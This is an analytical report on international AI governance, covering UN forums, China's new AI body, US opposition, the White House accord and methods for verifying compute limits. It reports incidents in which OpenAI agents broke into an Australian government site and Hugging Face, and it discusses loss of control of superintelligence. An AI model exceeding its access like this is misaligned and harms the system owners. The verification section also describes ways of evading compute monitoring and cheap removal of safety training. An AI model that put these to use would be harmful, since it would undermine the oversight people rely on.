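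Critics fear that a joint laboratory would speed up the work it was meant to make safe. It would bring together the best researchers and a great deal of compute, and much of what makes an AI more reliable also makes it more capable. Countries outside the project might see it as a threat and start their own. Supporters answer that companies are already racing, and that a single project can stop when its scientists see something alarming because nobody is about to overtake it. That answer holds only if the members can prevent rival projects elsewhere, so the consortium would need most of the enforcement measures that MIRI's treaty would need, in addition to its laboratory.

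The other fear is about power. CERN has no product that governments could use to dominate one another, whereas a monopoly on the strongest AI might be the most valuable possession in the world. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered a smaller version of the question and came down against merging the Western companies' efforts, largely because a merger would remove the rivals that keep any one project in check. An international laboratory would at least have several governments watching it. But it would be hard to persuade the country that supplied most of the chips to accept CERN's rule of one vote per member, and if votes were in proportion to contributions, that country might control the laboratory.

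Money is also an obstacle. CERN's budget is somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year, while the big technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it on data centers. States that wanted a laboratory at the frontier would have to take over some of the companies' computers. A laboratory that only studied safety would cost much less and do less to speed up frontier AI development, but companies would have to give it access to their models.

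### A seat for every state

In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI reported on seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries, all rich, had joined every initiative. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had joined none, and most of those were in the Global South, as Mills (2026) also notes in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*.

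The count slightly exaggerates the exclusion because it leaves out near-universal agreements such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Signing a declaration also gives a country little influence. But the finding gave the excluded states a strong argument about fairness. They also have a practical argument, because companies can build data centers in many places, and a government that never agreed to a safety rule has no reason to turn away a developer who wants to avoid it.

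The advisory body recommended the scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but not an international agency. It added that states might later need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on July 6, 2026. Guterres said it gave every country a seat at the table for the first time, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). All 193 states could take part, and 163 sent delegations. There were more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Security Council, which also discussed AI in the autumn, has only 15 members.

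The two days produced a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and no agreement that binds anyone. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw opinion converging on four points:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and gain real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
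- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

None of the four points mentions a limit on frontier AI or any check on the companies that build it. The consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, suggest why. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies and academics, put safety first. A government without enough electricity or engineers may reasonably worry more about missing AI's benefits than about superintelligence. People who want an agency to restrain frontier AI can't assume that a forum of all states would create one.

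It may be too early to expect more. New York University's Center on International Cooperation had advised planning the first two dialogues as one process. Its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against reducing the first to two days of scripted national statements and suggested using the months before the second to prepare more structured proposals. The experts who discussed Geneva at a Brookings meeting in July were mildly encouraged, and several saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the talk abstract.

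Participants in a workshop held around the Geneva meetings concluded that the international forums let people exchange views but do not show how anyone's contribution changes the outcome, according to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and human rights groups. If they are right, taking part in these forums may do little to make a government feel that the eventual rules are its own.

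The second session takes place in New York in May 2027, together with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly has not yet mandated a third, although the scientific panel has a three-year term. Unless states extend the Dialogue, the panel will continue to issue reports after the forum for discussing them has ended.

### China's organization and the November vote

China has used the complaint about exclusion to gather support for a body of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies that the United States partly skipped. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela,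 along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

The agreement describes an independent organization of governments that follows the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on safe, fair and beneficial AI. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) notes that Guterres attended the ceremony. The agreement's stated aims commit members to little. China can offer help with models, skills and infrastructure, which governments had ranked first in the UN consultations. The organization also has a founding treaty and a headquarters, which neither the UN Dialogue nor any Western proposal for an AI agency yet has.

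In late November 2026, Russia introduced a draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Its title expressed support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI, opposed a monopoly by a few countries and corporations, and called for wider access for developing nations. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The newspaper Kommersant reported that the draft also contained a clause on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

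The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China, India and Brazil voted in favor. The full Assembly will consider the text in December.

The states that voted against it gave several reasons, and few of them concerned the principle of a UN role:

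- The United States said that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun.
- Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- Britain said that the vote itself proved the lack of consensus.

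Russia replied that the draft duplicated nothing, and its deputy ambassador accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology. The Western governments probably disliked the sponsor as well as the text. European governments want the panel, and in February they voted to appoint its experts over American objections. But they do not want Russia to define the panel's place in the UN, and in November they opposed a resolution presented as supporting those experts.

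Some countries did not fit the division between the West and the rest. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the May session. Its objection is awkward for supporters of an open forum, because a government gains little from a seat if it can't afford to send a delegate.

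### Several bodies instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper predicted that AI would have several overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others, which political scientists call a "regime complex." It argued that AI affects too many fields for one organization to cover, and that the leading powers disagree too much to submit to one. Climate policy had already developed this way, through the UN convention, the G20, development banks and agreements among smaller groups of countries.

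Dividing the work among several bodies has some advantages. A small group can move ahead without waiting for everybody, and a deadlock in one body does not stop the others. Membership can also fit the job, since nearly every country can usefully report AI accidents but only a few can test a frontier model. But governments can take each question to whichever body is most likely to give the answer they want, and all the bodies may discuss a danger that none of them has the power to stop.

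The prediction has held up well. In the summer of 2026 alone, the G7 invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with national leaders in Évian, France. The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting and chose to focus on the 2.2 billion people still offline. The United States expanded Pax Silica, its partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, to 24 signatories, and 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favoring AI growth. Three weeks later, China signed up the founding members of its own organization.

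The American and Chinese groups compete, but some countries take part in both. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister signed the Shanghai agreement in July, a few weeks after the country joined Pax Silica. It also has a place on the ITU commission. Brazil signed in Shanghai and attended the G7 summit as a partner. Governments like these have little reason to want a single agency that would make them choose a side, and they may be able to carry proposals between the two.

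Overlap has also brought some agreement on the science. Experts at the Brookings meeting noted that the UN panel and the separate International AI Safety Report describe many of the same dangers, including threats to jobs and biological risks, and that both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because Bengio leads both efforts.

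The overlapping institutions Carnegie described were supposed to divide the work, but so far most have taken on the same part of it, which is convening, advising, sharing technology or securing supplies. None has taken on inspection, which would be the hardest job to share.

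## The case against a global agency

Opponents of a global agency are glad that no international body can inspect AI companies. The most powerful opponent is the United States government, which wants each country to make its own rules. Libertarians fear what an agency could do to ordinary citizens, and some researchers think the dangers of AI call for better engineering or stronger domestic institutions. Some of these arguments apply to any international body for AI, even a panel that only writes reports, while others apply only to a body that inspects or prohibits.

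### The American position

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. According to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*, he argued that AI could not improve people's lives under bureaucracies and central control. He offered American exports instead. He said a country is sovereign in AI if it owns and uses the best technology for its own people, and that it need not build everything itself first. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reports that on September 1 American officials urged the other G20 members to avoid new AI rules.

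Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on September 22, rejecting any "globalist scheme" of control. He also said the United States would now call AI "super intelligence," because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government would be careful, that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, and that law enforcement could "rein things in" if necessary. But his aim was to encourage AI, and he dismissed warnings that it could kill everyone.

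Kratsios explained the reasoning to the Security Council the next day. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express. He argued that international bodies should therefore share good practice and help countries build their own expertise, and that each country's representatives should then write its laws. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said his government had already worked with the leading companies on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. He supported diplomacy on AI as long as it did not "drift towards global governance," according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

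This position depends partly on how dangerous AI is judged to be. At the Council's AI debate in 2025, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation," according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. By the following September, few other governments spoke that way, and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump even with Xi Jinping.

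### What the Security Council heard

France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the meeting of September 23. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people the expertise to carry out cyber, biological and chemical attacks (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

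Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent." Companies say competition prevents them from slowing down. Bengio answered that the race resulted from their own choices, and he called for governments to license frontier AI. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

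Sam Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that people could keep it safe. He asked for common ways to measure capabilities and risks, quick incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing warnings about new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei proposed an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, common safety tests, and a way for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's promises.

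China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" and called for open-source AI that every country could use. He wanted stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said technology giants should submit to the law and public oversight. Russia was closer to the United States on one point, as its deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level, Xinhua reported in Chinese.

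Kratsios rejected more than the two American executives had requested. States can agree on safety tests or incident reports and still enforce the rules themselves. Amodei's proposal for verification would require more, because someone would have to carry out the checks.

### Who would hold the agency to account

Voters can remove legislators who write a bad AI law but not the director of an international agency, whose board may include governments that do not hold free elections. The agency's mistakes could also last longer, because many states would have to agree to correct them. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, and that AI changes faster than diplomats reach consensus.

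Altman gave part of the reply when he told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" must not make the most important decisions. Company executives are also unelected, and their choices already affect the whole world. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files. Australians cannot vote in California or Washington, but their government would have a vote in an international body. Parliaments would also have to ratify a treaty creating an agency, and a state could later withdraw.

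Every kind of agency raises a problem of accountability, which grows with the agency's power. A scientific panel gives no orders, while a certifying body would press national parliaments to pass particular laws, though the parliaments would still decide. If heads of government created that body by declaration, as Robert Trager suggests, they might not need their parliaments' approval, which makes the fastest route also the least democratic. MIRI's proposed treaty would need ratification, but it would then leave the main decisions to the United States and China.

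Kratsios's point about expertise can also be used to argue for an agency. The modest agency that Chesterman and Hall propose would train national regulators, which is very close to what Kratsios told the Council international bodies should do.

### Control over speech and computing

The libertarian case dates from the spring of 2023, when the Reason Foundation, an American think tank, replied to Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel's call for an agency. Marcus and Reuel had suggested that the agency might consider how governments could penalize the large-scale spread of misinformation. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objected that experts would decide what was true. National governments would impose the penalties, but any ruler who wanted to silence a critic could cite the agency as an impartial authority.

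Reason Foundation also rejected the comparison with nuclear power and aviation. It argued that the bodies in those fields have limited goals and can measure whether members meet them. People use generative AI for purposes that nobody can list in advance, so it is hard to say who would sign an agreement or what inspectors would check. A government that tried to enforce an agreement might have to monitor ordinary users. The essay added that Marcus and Reuel had promised a role for "society at large" without explaining who would choose its representatives.

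Fu Cong's speech gives some support to the worry about censorship, because he asked technology companies to counter misinformation and hate speech. Few people in the West would want a body with China as a leading member to define either term.

The best answer to this objection is to give the agency no power over speech. OpenAI's 2023 proposal left speech to national governments, Amodei's list for the Council covered weapons and safety tests, and Trager's standards would cover threats to public safety. The objection is therefore weak against most of the inspectorates and standards bodies that people propose now, but it is strong against the agency Marcus and Reuel had in mind, even though that agency would only have given advice.

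Officials who license large training runs would decide who may build the most powerful AI, and critics fear they could refuse a company for political reasons. Supporters of licensing reply that the rules would affect only a few very rich companies. That is true at first, but MIRI itself expects that limits on unmonitored chips would have to tighten quickly as algorithms improve, and officials would then need to control far more people's computers. This problem would arise for a body that prohibits AI development but not for a scientific panel.

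### The cost of delay

Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Kratsios calls the American approach "permissionless innovation," which usually means that people may try new things without first asking an official. The argument for it is that regulators have reason to be too cautious. They are blamed when they approve a harmful product, because the victims are visible, but the people who would have been helped by a product they held back may never know. A worldwide rule would also leave no freer country to show what the others were missing.

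As an example of the benefits that delay could hold back, Amodei told the Council that Anthropic had discovered a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes and treat disease. Restrictions can also make it harder for people to defend themselves. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to help fight off OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than similar American tools.

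Rules for frontier AI need not stop people from using the models they have. A safety test may delay the public's access to a valuable model, but people might never regain control of a superintelligence. Companies themselves accept some delay. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Delangue also supported some rules. He asked for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosure, and suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did.

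The risk of delay is not a reason to oppose a panel or an open forum, since neither can delay a product. Certification would cause some delay if it required tests before release. A ban on superintelligence would cause the most, possibly decades, and its supporters accept that. Their case depends on the danger being as great as they believe.

### Rules that only some countries keep

Opponents fear that an AI treaty would restrain the countries that keep their word while others cheat and catch up. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly broke the biological weapons treaty. A closed state can hide a laboratory more easily than a government or company in an open society, where employees can resign and speak to reporters, as Jacob Coxon did, and courts can demand documents. To anyone who shares Trump's view that there is no "second place" in the race with China, this risk is intolerable.

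Supporters reply that inspectors would catch cheats, but this depends on whether they can find large AI projects. Supporters also argue that a treaty would help even if inspectors failed. Without one, a closed government can build whatever it likes openly. A treaty would at least make the work harder by forcing it to be done in secret, without foreign chips or open collaboration. The United States would also have some protection if a rival cheated. Trump says it leads China "by a lot," and a country with a long lead can discover a breach and respond before it falls behind.

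Even a long lead shrinks during a pause if rivals keep working. The argument that rivals might cheat is therefore strongest against a long ban and weaker against safety tests, which slow a company without stopping it. It hardly applies to a scientific panel. Incident reporting falls in between, because an honest government might reveal its weaknesses to a rival that reports nothing.

### An agency that serves the companies

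Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that leading AI companies were using safety to seek regulatory capture. His suspicion is plausible. Audits and licenses are a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars but may be too expensive for a university or a start-up. The big companies also employ many of the experts an agency would need. And a company that shaped global rules would have an advantage in every country that adopted them.

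Events in Washington suggest that the worry is reasonable. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government had not published its rules for frontier models and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. That week, officials met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House. Insurance Journal observes that the largest AI companies want either less regulation or a hand in writing it.

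Leaving AI to national governments does not prevent regulatory capture if companies can influence one of those governments in private, and this has happened without any global agency. States could make a global agency harder to capture by publishing its standards, paying for it themselves, exempting small developers and giving seats to countries with no large AI company.

Any kind of international AI body is at risk of capture by companies. Even the ITU's commission, which only discusses AI, has company figures among its members. Companies have the most to gain from capturing a body that writes standards or grants licenses. They have less to gain under a ban, because a company can't use licenses to shut out rivals if nobody can get one. However, MIRI's draft would let officials approve special projects.

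### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the clearest example of what the American government prefers to an international agency. Trump signed it on September 29, six days after the Council meeting, with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

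Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, including biological and chemical ones, and makes sure its models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

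Trump called the accord "morally binding." Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* explains that this means political and reputational pressure. The accord gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump expected the companies to police each other. He also said he would appoint somebody to oversee them. The accord's text allows that the government might eventually turn the steps into law.

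The accord has advantages over a treaty. The companies agreed to it at once, outside auditors would see more than foreign governments do, and lawmakers could later make its steps compulsory. But WSVN notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and a company faces no penalty for ignoring the reports. No Chinese company signed. Two weeks later, about 400 scientists, including Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

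Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, had objected to this kind of arrangement at the Council before the companies signed. He said governments "cannot outsource to private companies" their first duty, to protect their people (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He wanted rigorous tests and enough access for governments to judge what the companies were doing.

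### Existing law, better engineering and resilience

The EU's AI Act is a binding alternative to a global agency. Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of technology policy at the European Commission, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Report. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and the Commission can fine the developers of general-purpose models. It is less certain that the Act covers the summer's incidents, because it exempts a company's research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Europe also cannot police a model that a company never offers there. France, which is bound by the Act, still wants an international framework.

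LeCun regards the incidents as engineering failures. On his view, they call for better test environments, which governments can get without a new institution. The UN's scientific panel gives him some support, since it also blamed poor cybersecurity in its brief. But the panel worried more about the agents' goals, which better test environments would not correct. An engineering failure can also call for an international response. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 came from a flawed reactor and operators' mistakes, and within five months states had adopted two conventions, on early warning and on emergency help, that gave the IAEA new duties.

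In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly for prioritizing reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow.

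A resilient society patches its software quickly, keeps hospitals running during an attack and can detect an unusual disease early. These measures help regardless of the source of the danger, protect against countries that cheat, and can begin without anyone's permission. They also suit Kratsios's preference for national expertise. Governments can pursue both resilience and an agency, as Miliband proposed when he listed stronger defenses alongside testing and transparency.

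Resilience may be too slow where AI is improving fastest. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Hacking is a checkable task, because an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did, but they still have to persuade thousands of organizations to repair their systems. No amount of patching would be enough if a company lost control of an AI far more capable than the people defending against it.

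## Can compliance with AI rules be checked?

Opponents of a treaty expect some states to cheat, but supporters think inspectors would catch them. The amount of checking a body needs depends on its job. A panel that only writes reports needs almost none. A body that certifies countries needs national regulators who can see what their own companies do. An inspectorate or a ban has to work even when a government is actively hiding something, and most doubts about checking concern that case.

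### What inspectors would check

Depending on the rules, inspectors might need to know where AI chips are, what large training runs companies carry out, whether a company tested a model before release, and how people use it afterward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into confirming that declared data centers do what the state says they do and confirming that the state has no large undeclared ones.

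| What to check | Method | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Sales records and visits to check serial numbers | In use for export controls | Forged papers and dummy servers |
| Where chips are | Timed signals between chips and servers at known places | Prototype | Misses chips in transit or storage |
| Undeclared data centers | Satellite images, permits and electricity records | In use by researchers | Small sites look ordinary |
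| Training at a known site | Power meters on the supply cable | Works in simulation | Other work with a similar rhythm causes false alarms |
| What a training run computed | Records from the chips, which inspectors partly recompute | Research | Today's chips lack tamper-resistant recorders |
| Tests before release | Outside experts examine the model | In use, often voluntary | The released model may differ from the tested one |
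| Use of a model | Cloud companies' customer and billing records | In use | No records when people run their own copies |

Methods for tracking chips are furthest along, because the United States already limits their export. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate visits to data centers as highly effective but expensive. Visits can also fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the machines actually run. They also suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest American embassy within a day or two, which would be hard to do if the chips were in another country.

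The timed signals rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip answers with a secret key that identifies it. If the answer arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away. Someone who took over one of the servers could falsify the result. Nvidia is building a version of this system, and Congress may soon require location checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that lawmakers have cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defense bill. The act covers chips that leave the United States, so an agreement between countries on equal terms would need another system for the chips that stay.

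Power meters could help show whether a known data center is training an AI model. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's electricity use rises and falls in a rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the software recognized at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods without training.

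Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary greatly how much work the chips did in each cycle. It hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, training this way took roughly two to four times as much compute. These results come from simulated data centers, and meter readings can't show whether a detected run is forbidden.

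Inspectors would need records from the chips to learn what a training run computed. In one scheme, the developer saves copies of the partly trained model at intervals, and inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether the results match. Ansari (2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) rated 20 hardware methods by readiness and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but engineers added the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Chips with trustworthy meters might take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread.

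Baker and colleagues hope that states will eventually combine six largely independent methods of checking compliance: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying. They acknowledge that engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. Whistleblowers need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

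### What a large training run looks like from outside

Suppose a treaty requires permission for any training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it achieves 40 percent of that. A single chip would then need 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵), or 2.5 × 10¹¹, seconds to finish the run. A company would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do more than twice as much work each, so fewer than 15,000 would be enough, and the power would fall too, though by less.

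Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can usually identify a data center with about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts, because it has large cooling equipment on a fairly small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below.

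A data center is easier to recognize in a picture than to find in a large country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the research group Epoch AI warning that its searches of public sources can miss sites under 100 megawatts, which would include the 40-megawatt site. Sales records help narrow the search. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 could complete the 10²⁶ run in about a month.

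The largest data centers have grown so much that a developer may no longer need to hide a building to break a computing limit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, xAI's Colossus 2 was due to have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, compared with 100,000 for the leading sites in mid-2024. At 40 percent use, it could finish the 10²⁶ run in about two days. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws about 691 megawatts, TechSpot reports, or 17 times as much as the site in the example. Such sites are easy to find in satellite images, but the images can't show a forbidden run that takes one weekend. For a limit of 10²⁶, inspectors would therefore learn more from meters and records inside the largest known sites than from searching for secret ones.

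MIRI's draft treaty sets a much lower limit of 10²⁴ operations, which Colossus 2 could reach in half an hour. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would take about a month to reach it and would look like any other commercial building. MIRI therefore relies more on counting chips than on spotting data centers.

### The nuclear agency's tools compared

To judge what is practical, Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools the IAEA uses when it evaluates a country. She asked how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it needed several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could start within a year. She discusses three at length because their feasibility differs so much.

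The agency's Open Source Information System gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it from public material without anyone's consent. It could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments. Epoch's data center catalog already does part of this.

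Under the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, states tell the International Atomic Energy Agency more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, and they may report monthly instead of yearly. AI companies could likewise publish their compute use, incidents, and the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. Many already publish a "system card" that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Companies would be unlikely to report their own violations, however. Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting as medium because it depends on the companies' goodwill, though the threat of legislation might encourage them.

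The third tool, the Physical Inventory Listing, is an itemized list of all the nuclear material at a site, used to calculate whether any is missing. For AI, a company would confidentially list its chips, servers, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

That obstacle is mainly political. The United States already requires some foreign data centers to keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year in return for easier access to them, Avellar and Grunewald note. Chips are also easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they have serial numbers and inspectors can count them exactly. They rarely fail, too. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, so inspectors would have reason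 to question a company that said it had thrown away 5 percent.

Inspectors would therefore learn least about a determined cheat from the tools that are easiest to adopt. Krawec's broader lesson from the IAEA is that inspectors should never rely on one source. The agency compares a state's reports with its own inspectors' measurements and with what others publish. For AI, inspectors could compare a company's chip inventory with the manufacturer's sales records and the site's electricity use, so a cheat would have to falsify all three consistently. Krawec recommends a joint research program on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI.

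### Better algorithms, copied models and secrets

Better algorithms would steadily reduce the number of chips needed in the example. If they cut the compute needed by two-thirds a year, the rate that MIRI's researchers cite, the work of the 29,000 chips would take fewer than 10,000 after one year, about 1,000 after three and about 120 after five. A site that satellites could easily see would shrink to little more than the size of a shipping container. A violator might also spread the work over many small sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained modest models using computers on several continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

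Koopmanschap and Barten reply that tracking new chips works at any scale. Because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But any chips they missed might go on working for years. Algorithmic progress would also weaken a freeze more than a rule on testing, because a secret project with 1,000 chips would eventually pass a frontier that stood still but stay well behind one that kept moving.

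Tracking chips does little to control trained models that people have already copied. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A rule that applies only to large amounts of compute would not catch this. Gomes proposes chips that can prove what they are running and restrict large jobs that lack this proof. This would help with future chips, but not with the computers people already own.

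It would be better to check models before companies release them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that developers notify the government before a frontier training run, protect the model from theft, and let outside experts test it. In time, they might need permission for both the run and the release. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the released model was the one submitted for testing, and the checks would come too late if someone stole the model first.

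Inspection could also expose secrets. Companies already fear this, and governments that use the same data centers for military work would have even more to lose. Some political scientists think arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure a rival would also help it plan an attack.

Engineers are trying to limit what inspectors learn. A power meter outside the building shows electricity use but no code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data passing through the cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world, as evidence for later checks. Baker and colleagues propose doing the checking on a small computer cluster that both states have secured, so that neither side's officials see the other's models.

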